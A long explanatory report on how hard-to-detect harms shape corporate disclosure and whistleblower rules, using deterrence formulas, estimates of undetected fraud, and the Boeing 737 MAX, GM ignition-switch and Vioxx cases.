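# How the Detectability of Harm Shapes Corporate Disclosure and Whistleblower Rules

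## What makes a harm easy or hard to conceal

Companies usually learn about the harm their products and practices cause before anyone else does, because they run the tests, receive the complaints and keep the files. Disclosure law responds by requiring companies to reveal certain facts, and whistleblower law by protecting employees who reveal them without the company's permission. Both kinds of rules cover company accounts, aircraft, medicines and chemicals, and legislatures have recently begun to extend them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (the exact definition varies by law).

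Disclosure and whistleblower rules are needed more when a harm is hard for outsiders to notice. People will notice a gas explosion without a whistleblower, but if a solvent slightly raises the rate of a common cancer near a factory, exposing the harm may take both a whistleblower and a statistician. In this report, a harm is fast-surfacing if people outside the company notice it within hours to weeks of the act that causes it, and slow-emerging if it appears only after months or decades, or builds up in amounts too small to notice individually.

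### Surfacing time, attribution and custody of evidence

Speed is only part of the matter. Three things decide whether a harm can stay hidden, and they vary separately.

Surfacing time is the time between a harmful act and someone outside the company noticing the harm. When a restaurant serves bad oysters, the harm surfaces in about a day. The harm from lead pipes that a landlord leaves in a house may take many years to surface, because a child who drinks the tap water changes too gradually for anyone to notice from day to day.

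People can notice a harm without being able to attribute it, which means tracing it to the practice that caused it. A man with asthma knows within minutes that he is having trouble breathing, but a neighbour's wood stove, pollen or a cold could each have brought on the attack, and his doctor may never be able to tell him which did. If forty people on the street have attacks on evenings when the stove burns, and few have them on other evenings, the stove becomes a good suspect, even though no single attack proves that it was the cause. Each patient knows only about their own attacks, so someone has to collect the cases to find this pattern.

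Custody of evidence refers to who holds the records needed to see or attribute the harm. Suppose a family visits a care home and finds their mother with a broken hip. The injury is obvious, and they suspect it happened because nobody answered her bell in the night. The call log and the staff rota would confirm or rule this out, but both are in the manager's office.

So a harm can surface at once and still leave a company plenty of room for concealment. The company also has different degrees of control over surfacing time, attribution, and custody of the records. Surfacing time depends mostly on physics and biology. The company partly controls attribution, since it can decide whether to pay for the study that would connect the illness to the product. It controls custody almost entirely, and can choose never to create the record.

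A harm also differs from a latent hazard, which is a dangerous condition that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a skipped safety test or a chained fire exit in a cinema. The chained exit causes harm only when there is a fire. Until then, there is no victim to notice the problem, so surfacing time has not begun, and only an inspector or an employee is likely to raise it.

The Harvard legal economist Shavell (2012) points out that authorities ordinarily check compliance with a regulation whether or not harm has occurred, while courts examine compliance with the negligence rule (the duty to take reasonable care) only after harm. For example, a fire inspector can fine a cinema for a blocked exit before anyone is hurt, but a court hearing a negligence suit examines the exit only after someone has died because of it. Shavell considers this an advantage of negligence, because courts have far fewer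 cases to examine and enforcement costs less. That advantage assumes that someone will trace the harm to its cause.

### What each response can supply

There are three common responses to concealment, and each supplies different missing information.

Internal reporting means raising a concern inside the company, with a manager, a hotline or the board. It lets the people who saw the problem tell the people with the power to stop it. It is the earliest of the responses and the best suited to latent hazards, since an engineer who knows that somebody skipped a test can speak up before anyone is hurt. But it doesn't change who holds the records, and if the people who receive the report profit from the practice, the information goes no further.

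A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Whistleblower protection, which bans dismissing or punishing the person and sometimes adds a reward, matters most when the obstacle is that the company holds the evidence. An insider can tell a regulator that a document exists, what it says and where it is kept. If the company has already done the research, an insider can also help show that its product caused an illness. But whistleblowers can report only what someone inside the company knows, so protecting them will not reveal a link the company has never looked for.

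Mandatory disclosure can be event-triggered or periodic. Event-triggered rules require a company to report after a defined incident. They can reveal the cause of a harm that everyone has already noticed, or an incident that only the company has seen. But they work only if someone recognises that an event has happened, and slow-emerging harms, such as lead in drinking water, often involve no distinct event. Periodic rules suit slow harms and latent hazards better because they require reports at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. However, they reveal only the facts that the law asks for, and its drafters have to guess which facts will matter.

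None of these brings the forty asthma cases together for comparison. That requires active surveillance, in which a regulator or researcher searches data for harm instead of waiting for reports. Active surveillance is the natural remedy when harm is hard to trace to its cause, but it requires access to the data, which depends on who holds it.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Concealment matters for a second reason. It changes what a harmful practice costs the company. Suppose for the moment that managers care only about money. They will compare what the practice saves with what they expect to pay for it, and the expected payment has a simple formula:

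expected penalty today = pF / (1 + r)^t

Here p is the detection probability (the chance that anyone ever discovers and penalises the practice), F is the penalty, r is the discount rate (the yearly rate at which the company marks down future money), and t is the number of years until detection.

The top half of the formula dates to Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century, and Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave it its modern form. In Becker's account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Becker meant this to cover every sort of violation, including white-collar crime. For someone who is risk-neutral, and so weighs only averages, only the probability of punishment multiplied by its size matters. For example, Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, explains that a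 risk-neutral party treats a 10% chance of owing $100,000 the same as a certain bill for $10,000.

Becker's product does not account for when a fine is paid, so the formula adds a denominator that applies a standard present-value discount for the delay. At 8% a year, a fine of 300 due in 25 years costs about 44 today, because 44 set aside now would grow to about 300 by then.

A hypothetical company saves 100 today through a harmful practice and faces a fine of 300 if the authorities find out. Its discount rate is 8%.

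| Situation | p | t (years) | F | Expected penalty today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm surfaces fast | 0.9 | 1 | 300 | 250 |
| Harm emerges slowly | 0.3 | 25 | 300 | 13 |
| Slow harm, much larger fine | 0.3 | 25 | 2,280 | 100 |
| Slow harm, detection likelier | 0.6 | 25 | 300 | 26 |
| Slow harm, detection sooner | 0.3 | 5 | 300 | 61 |
| Slow harm, detection likelier and sooner | 0.6 | 5 | 300 | 122 |

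A company that saves 100 from a harmful practice will expect to lose 250 if the harm surfaces quickly. If the harm emerges slowly, the same fine has an expected cost of only 13, so a company that considers only money goes ahead. The fine would have to rise to about 2,280 for the company to break even.

In this example, delay reduces the expected penalty more than a lower chance of detection does. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.3 divides the expected penalty by three, while moving detection from year 1 to year 25 divides it by more than six. Even if detection in year 25 were certain, the fine would be equivalent to only 44 today. Doubling the chance of detection would not be enough to deter the company, nor would bringing detection forward by twenty years, but doing both would deter it without changing the fine.

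The 8% discount rate is a choice, but even at 3% the slow case comes to only 43. Keeping F fixed is a more serious problem, because a practice that runs for 25 years will usually injure more people than one that lasts a year. But if the penalty grew by 8% a year, exactly cancelling the discount, the expected penalty would be 90, still short of 100, because a 30% chance of detection is too low regardless of when detection occurs.

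The assumption about managers is weaker, and it fails in both directions. Some people will not poison a river however much they would gain, and Becker allows for this with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law. But the manager who approves the practice may have retired by year ten, in which case a fine on the company in year 25 costs him nothing.

A simple problem with setting the fine at 2,280 is that the company may not have that much money. Becker's analysis otherwise seems to recommend such a fine. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, an authority can reduce the chance of conviction, raise the punishment in proportion, and maintain the same deterrence while spending less on police and courts. Taken to the limit, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. Becker does mention one obstacle to this policy: judges and juries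 may be unwilling to convict.

That problem is central to Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which examines when society should rely on lawsuits after the fact and when it should set safety rules beforehand. Shavell identifies four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Slow-emerging harm weakens the case for relying on lawsuits because victims who cannot tell what caused their illness do not sue, and 25 years is long enough for a company to shrink, split or go bankrupt. Consistent with this, Shavell concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints.

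Regulation also has a weakness, because the company understands its process better than any inspector does. In Shavell's companion piece, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), neither regulation nor liability gets the level of risk right by itself. The regulator knows too little, and the chance that a company will escape suit or be unable to pay weakens the threat of liability. Using both is generally better. Mandatory disclosure gives the regulator some of the knowledge it lacks in the model, and it can give victims grounds for a suit.

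The formula applies to ordinary carefulness as well as to calculated wrongdoing. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident causes a loss of 100 and happens 15% of the time if no precautions are taken. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the risk to 10%, while high care costs 6 and reduces it to 8%. An injurer who must pay for every accident faces a total expected cost of 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so he chooses moderate care, which is also best for society.

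If victims trace only a third of the accidents to him and nothing else changes, his costs become 5, about 6.3 and about 8.7, and taking no care is cheapest. With these numbers, he switches to no care as soon as his chance of paying falls below 60%. Poor attribution alone is enough to stop the precautions in this example, even though nobody has hidden anything.

### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

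For most harms, nobody knows how low the probability of detection (p) is, because undetected cases are missing from the data. Corporate fraud is a partial exception, since the collapse of one accounting firm made it possible to estimate p.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud escapes notice in normal times, using the scrutiny that followed the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron, and it collapsed after Enron's accounting scandal broke that autumn. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists and short-sellers also searched these companies for similar scandals.

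The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny of Andersen's former clients could expose it but could not have prevented it. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had cheated as much as other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed everything they had done. Under those assumptions, dividing the rate of exposure among the other companies by the rate among Andersen's former clients gives the share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny catches.

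One measure of fraud is restatements that correct more than a clerical error in a company's published accounts. Based on the published totals and ratio, about 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14%) had one exposed, compared with about 117 of the 2,404 other companies (5%). The second rate is 0.34 times the first. For securities fraud that auditors uncovered, the ratio is 0.29. Dyck and colleagues pool the two measures and get a best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that about two-thirds of corporate fraud is never detected.

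The first assumption holds up fairly well, since Andersen's clients looked no more prone to fraud than other companies on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. The economists repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. This second result also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and did not just speed up discoveries that would have happened anyway.

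The other assumption is surely false, since no audit finds everything. But if some of the Andersen clients' frauds stayed hidden too, ordinary detection catches fewer than one in three frauds, so two-thirds is a minimum for the share that goes undetected.

The figure is still rough. Auditors uncovered only 21 of these frauds in the whole sample, 7 of them among former Andersen clients, so a few more or fewer cases would change the ratio considerably. Two broader measures gave higher detection rates, 0.47 for all securities fraud and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. Dyck and colleagues treat both as too high, because new auditors do not look for offenses such as price-fixing and the SEC had little to gain from pursuing a defunct firm's audits. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse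 and Zingales, 2014), put detection at one quarter. It is also unclear what counts as "fraud" here, because the companies settled the lawsuits in the data before any verdict and no court established intent.

The one-third figure should not be applied to physical or psychological harm. Fraud in this study means misleading investors, and the evidence is in accounts that an outside auditor examines every year. No outsider reviews a company's toxicology files that often. A sharp drop in a large company's share price also leads specialist lawyers to file suit and search its reports for misstatements, but a tumour in one customer does not move the share price. Even for fraud, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that employees, the media and industry regulators matter more to detection than investors, auditors or the SEC.

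Harms also differ in how easily they can be attributed to a cause. Comparing a company's true figures with its published ones is more or less enough to find a misstatement. But an investigator with a company's complete medical research may know that a product raises the risk of heart attacks and still not know whether it caused a particular patient's heart attack. With depression or anxiety, even how to measure the harm is disputed.

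Some of the fraud data involve other kinds of wrongdoing. In the lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues collected, 35% of the securities violations consist of failing to disclose an underlying breach of the law. They give the example of the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because it had not told them how much of its revenue came from fixing prices with Christie's. But the shareholders sued after the Department of Justice had investigated and brought an indictment. Cases like this enter the data only after someone else has found the underlying offence, so they are little help in estimating how often such offences stay hidden.

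The chance of detection must be well above a third for a harm that kills people in public. It is probably below a third for a harm that slightly raises the rate of a common illness, but we can't estimate how far below from the Andersen episode.

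## Boeing and General Motors: visible crashes and undisclosed causes

An airliner crash is one of the hardest corporate harms to hide. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board, and both crashes were public knowledge within hours. But Boeing held the test results, emails and design documents that explained why the aircraft was dangerous. General Motors (GM) was in a similar position with an ignition switch that could shut off a moving car. Police and families saw the wrecks but had little chance of working out what had caused them.

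Much of what the public knows about Boeing's part comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. They wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records and information from many whistleblowers. Because the report is harsh and comes from one party's staff, its judgements about motive deserve more caution than the dates and emails in it.

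### How MCAS caused two crashes

The MAX is a version of the 737, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, first certified in 1967. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines in a different position on the wing, which made it less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

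MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain wrote down the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches.

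A new crew flew the same aircraft the next day, 29 October 2018, without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes, killing 157 people.

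The mechanism behind the Lion Air crash was identified quickly. Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin about false sensor readings that could push the nose down, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document named MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, twelve days after the crash, and only because airlines had asked. Indonesia's investigators published their final report in October 2019. Finding out what Boeing had known before the crash took longer and depended on the company's own records.

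### What Boeing left out

Boeing wanted pilots who flew the previous 737 to move to the MAX without training in a simulator. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would owe a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause put between $200 million and nearly $400 million at stake.

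MCAS threatened that plan. In June 2013, Boeing employees noted that calling it a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact", and they agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

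Boeing's most important omission may be a simulator test from November 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, pilots should be able to respond to such a condition within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the investigators found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots.

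No rule required Boeing to share this result. The committee's staff concede this and use it to argue for a disclosure requirement. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. If they are right, tougher enforcement of the existing rules would not have revealed the test.

Boeing had less excuse for its silence about a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing told its supplier that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which left it inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing decided to leave the repair until 2020. It prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it, and in August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. The FAA's acting head later said that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once Boeing had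 included it in the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft.

| Fact | Boeing knew by | When it came out |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | November 2012 | October 2019, at a House hearing |
| MCAS had more power at low speed | March 2016 | After the first crash |
| The sensor alert did not work on most aircraft | August 2017 | After the first crash |

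These were latent hazards for the 17 months that the MAX carried passengers before the first fatal crash.

### What employees raised

Boeing had a way to tell the regulator about such problems. The FAA delegates part of its work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who check designs on the agency's behalf. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted those concerns.

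Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Something close to this happened on both fatal flights.

The representative who raised the 2016 concerns did not take them to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test, and the House investigators found no evidence that any of them reported it. The representatives worked for the regulator but were paid by Boeing, which helps explain why. In a 2016 internal survey that a whistleblower gave the committee, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

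Fear was probably only part of the problem. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. Teal had an obvious interest in saying so. But if he was telling the truth, he approved the redesign without the facts he needed to see the danger, though others at Boeing had them.

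Boeing also turned down a proposal that might have helped pilots recognise bad data. In 2013 an engineer suggested installing synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Boeing already used it on the 787, but managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The dispute became public in October 2019, after both crashes, when newspapers reported a complaint by Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank.

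Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, that built the 737 MAX, raised concerns before anyone had died. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that schedule pressure was damaging quality and safety. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft.

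Pierson waited five weeks for a meeting. He later testified that he told Campbell the military would temporarily stop production over problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production and brought back retired workers to keep the line moving. The Lion Air plane crashed three months later.

Acting on Pierson's warning might not have prevented the crashes. He warned about workmanship in the factory, but the fatal flaw was in the design of the MCAS software. Boeing could have fixed everything he complained about and left MCAS as it was. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air aircraft had come from a repair shop in Florida, and the airline's mechanic had installed it. The representative who worried about sensor readings in 2016 came much closer to identifying the cause.

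### The months between the crashes

The second crash came 132 days after the first. By then the FAA knew how MCAS had contributed to the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 its analysts had calculated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people.

The FAA nevertheless allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That month, Boeing acknowledged to the agency that before certification it had not used simulator tests to evaluate combinations of failures that could set off MCAS, and that it had not redone its failure assessments after the 2016 redesign. The FAA did not treat either omission as a breach of its regulations.

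In January 2019 Boeing was still arguing that printed materials would be enough to teach pilots about MCAS. The FAA replied on 1 March that the new software might require more than printed materials. Nine days later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

This complicates the idea that disclosure solves the problem. The FAA lacked the 10-second test, but it already had a forecast of 15 crashes. According to the committee's staff, the FAA said it did not ground the aircraft because it lacked the data to do so. The staff also describe FAA managers overruling the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour on other design questions. More information from Boeing would have helped only if someone at the FAA had been willing to act on it.

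### The criminal case and the 2020 law

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold off on pursuing a charge as long as the company meets certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct.

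In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

After the change of administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) gives the terms of the 2025 agreement that replaced it: a new fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families, and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

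O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the agreement did not provide the accountability the flying public needed. Prosecutors had argued that they might lose at trial. The Texas Lawbook reported that O'Connor called this argument "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission covering every element of the charge. He still concluded that precedent prevented him from refusing to dismiss the charge.

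The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied the families' petitions on 31 March 2026. It ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights as crime victims, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May, the court refused to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. The new fund and a $500 million fund from 2021 bring compensation under the two agreements to $944.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. That averages about $2.7 million for each person killed.

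Judged only by the fine, the omissions look like a reasonable gamble. The new fine is about as large as the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest on its firm orders alone, and it came nine years after the 2016 redesign. At a discount rate of 8% a year, $243.6 million due in nine years was worth only about $122 million in 2016.

But the fine was a small part of what the crashes cost Boeing. The company also had to pay the families and fund safety measures, and regulators grounded its best-selling aircraft for at least 18 months. Boeing's managers probably did not expect a crash, since no sensible manager would have accepted all that to protect the Southwest contract. A higher chance of detection does much less to deter people who believe the harm won't happen than people who know they are causing harm and hope nobody will notice.

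Congress responded later in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information during certification, including the workings and possible failures of systems that act without a pilot's command. It also extends aviation whistleblower protection, which had covered airline employees and contractors, to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

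The disclosure duty suits a latent hazard because it applies before an aircraft carries passengers. Its weak point is that it depends on a judgement about what counts as safety-critical, and both Boeing and the FAA failed to classify MCAS that way. The whistleblower provision matters because an engineer who disagrees with a classification can now tell the regulator with some legal protection.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

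The two MAX crashes were so large and similar that investigators were bound to compare them. GM's crashes were scattered across the country and happened one car at a time.

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars, the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. To a police officer, the crash looked as if the driver had simply lost control.

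GM engineers knew early on that the switch did not meet the company's specification and that cars were stalling. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM later hired to investigate, found that staff had treated the stalls as a customer inconvenience rather than a safety defect because they did not realise that the key moving out of position also disabled the airbags. The problem passed from committee to committee for years. Valukas also described what employees called the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan but no one intended to carry it out.

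Retaliation does not explain much of this, since employees reported the stalling and others discussed it at length. A rule against punishing them would have changed little, because the reports described the stalling as a nuisance and nobody had connected it to the deaths.

A GM engineer approved a stronger switch for later cars but did not give it a new part number. GM's own investigators then struggled to understand why only the older cars had the problem, since the records suggested that all the cars had the same switch. An engineer working for the family of a dead driver found the answer by comparing the switch from her car with a newer one. GM eventually recalled the cars.

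The family's engineer was able to make that discovery without a whistleblower because GM was not the only one with access to the evidence. Anyone could take a switch out of a car and measure it, whereas only Boeing could produce the 10-second test.

### Early-warning data and near-miss reports

The American car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), could have found the defect sooner. Under the TREAD Act, which Congress passed after a series of rollovers in Ford vehicles with Firestone tyres, carmakers must periodically report death and injury claims, complaints, warranty claims and other signs of trouble to NHTSA.

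NHTSA had data about airbags that failed to inflate in GM cars, and a crash report that linked one such failure to the position of the ignition key. Its staff considered opening an investigation but did not. The Transportation Department's inspector general later criticised both the data that carmakers supplied and NHTSA's analysis of it.

Such defects are hard to detect partly because carmakers sort their reports by component. One owner complains about a stalled engine, another about the steering, and a family files a claim about an airbag. All three cars may have had the same faulty switch, but the reports go into different categories, and an analyst who doesn't know that the airbags depend on the key's position has no reason to connect them. The TREAD Act gave NHTSA the numbers but not the engineering knowledge needed to interpret them.

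Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send confidential accounts of near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system for the FAA, so reports go to an agency that cannot punish the people who file them. NASA's staff remove names before sharing what they learn. If a pilot promptly reports an unintentional violation, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

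Nobody can say with confidence how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because nobody can count the crashes that would have happened without a warning. The reports are also voluntary, so an increase may mean that flying has become more dangerous or just that more pilots are willing to report problems.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the aircraft's crew survived the same fault and knew which switches stopped it, which is the kind of information a near-miss report can contain. A fuller entry in the maintenance log could have given the next crew that information. A confidential reporting system would probably have been too slow, since the aircraft flew again the next day. ASRS is also better suited to mistakes in the air than to a simulator result in a manufacturer's files.

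After the GM scandal, Congress created a reward programme for whistleblowers in the car industry. NHTSA can pay insiders a share of the penalties if their information leads to a large enough fine. The first award went to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were too slow to recall cars with defective engines. The programme favours people who report violations after the fact. An employee who persuades a company to fix a switch before the company breaks any rule has probably saved more lives, but gets no award because there is no penalty to share.

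### Before and after a crash

Before a crash, an insider may be the only person who can reveal the danger. Boeing had the 10-second test for almost six years before the Lion Air crash, and no passenger or airline could have discovered it. But early warnings are hard to judge. Engineers on a large aircraft programme disagree all the time, and most of the designs they worry about presumably never kill anyone. A regulator who received Pierson's email and the 2016 concerns about sensor readings could not easily have told which was closer to a disaster.

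The first crash changed that, because from November 2018 the FAA knew that a false sensor reading could set off MCAS. The main reason for letting the MAX fly was the belief that pilots could cope, and the 10-second test was direct evidence against it. An insider who disclosed the test during those 132 days would have helped the FAA answer a question it was already asking. The FAA might still have done nothing, given how it treated its own forecast. But pilots' unions and foreign regulators could also have used the test, and in March several foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

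After the second crash, whistleblowers helped the House committee understand the pressure on Boeing's authorized representatives. Their information can help prevent future failures, but it came too late for the people on the two flights. An insider at GM had much longer to prevent deaths, because the cars stayed on the road after each fatal accident. Disclosing the link between the switch and the airbag failures at any time before the recall could have saved lives.

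## Vioxx: heart attacks that looked like ordinary illness

Police officers blamed bad driving for crashes caused by GM's faulty switch, but each crash at least needed an explanation. The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, and doctors rarely look for an unusual cause when an older person has one. The American drug company Merck sold Vioxx (generic name rofecoxib) from May 1999 to September 2004, mainly for arthritis, and about 20 million Americans reportedly took it.

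Regulators at the time relied mainly on passive reporting, which means waiting for doctors, patients and companies to send in cases of harm they suspect a medicine caused. This works fairly well for rare illnesses. Acute liver failure is so unusual that a doctor who sees it in someone taking a new diabetes drug will probably suspect the drug. A heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis raises no such suspicion.

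### Why no single doctor would notice

The median rate in the control groups of Merck's trials was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest of research for family doctors. If a drug doubled that rate, a doctor with 50 patients who took it for five years would expect, on average, about 0.7 heart attacks among them instead of about 0.4.

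| | Background rate | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| Average gap between heart attacks among the doctor's 50 patients | 14 years | 7 years |
| Chance that the doctor sees none in five years | 70% | 48% |
| Chance that the doctor sees two or more in five years | 5% | 16% |
| Heart attacks a year among a million patients | 1,450 | 2,900 |

Even at the doubled rate, nearly half of such doctors would see no heart attacks. About one in six would see two or more, but one in twenty would see that many even if the drug were harmless, so a doctor with two cases can't tell the drug's effect from chance. Yet across a million patients, the drug causes 1,450 extra heart attacks a year.

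Someone has to compare large groups of people to detect the heart attacks Vioxx causes. If 10,000 people take Vioxx for a year and 10,000 similar people don't, the first group will have about 29 heart attacks and the second 14 or 15, a difference barely too large to attribute to chance.

The World Health Organization keeps a database of suspected drug reactions from more than 100 countries. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) found that the first report linking a heart attack to Vioxx reached this database in late 2003, more than four years after the drug went on sale. The reports passed the usual threshold for a warning signal only in the last quarter of 2004, when Vioxx was already off the market. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, and 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened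 before the withdrawal. Presumably most people reported a heart attack only after hearing that Vioxx might have caused it.

### What the trials found

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx after a six-month priority review, hoping it would cause fewer stomach problems than older painkillers. An FDA reviewer had already noted a theoretical risk of clots and heart attacks, and wrote that only a larger group of patients could settle the question. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004, Senator John Breaux asked how the agency could approve the drug with that question open (*FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005). Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, replied that Merck had tested Vioxx in trials with about 5,000 patients and that seeing no sign of a risk there was "pretty reassuring".

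It was less reassuring than it sounds. Even if all 5,000 had taken Vioxx for a full year, a doubled risk would have meant 14 or 15 heart attacks instead of 7, at the rates in the table. Some of them took a placebo (a dummy pill) or another painkiller.

Merck had begun a larger trial, VIGOR, before the approval. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that the trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either a high dose of Vioxx (50 mg a day) or naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, and serious stomach and bowel problems were about half as common in the Vioxx group. But 0.5% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

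VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which was reasonable because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. But to explain the whole difference in heart attacks between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five, far more than aspirin does.

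The version of VIGOR that most doctors read, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group when there had been 20. The journal's editors said in December 2005 that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three missing heart attacks months before publication. The authors answered that the three had happened after the trial's planned cut-off date for heart problems. The editors objected that the trial had kept counting stomach problems after that date, a difference that favoured Vioxx. Merck had given the FDA all 20.

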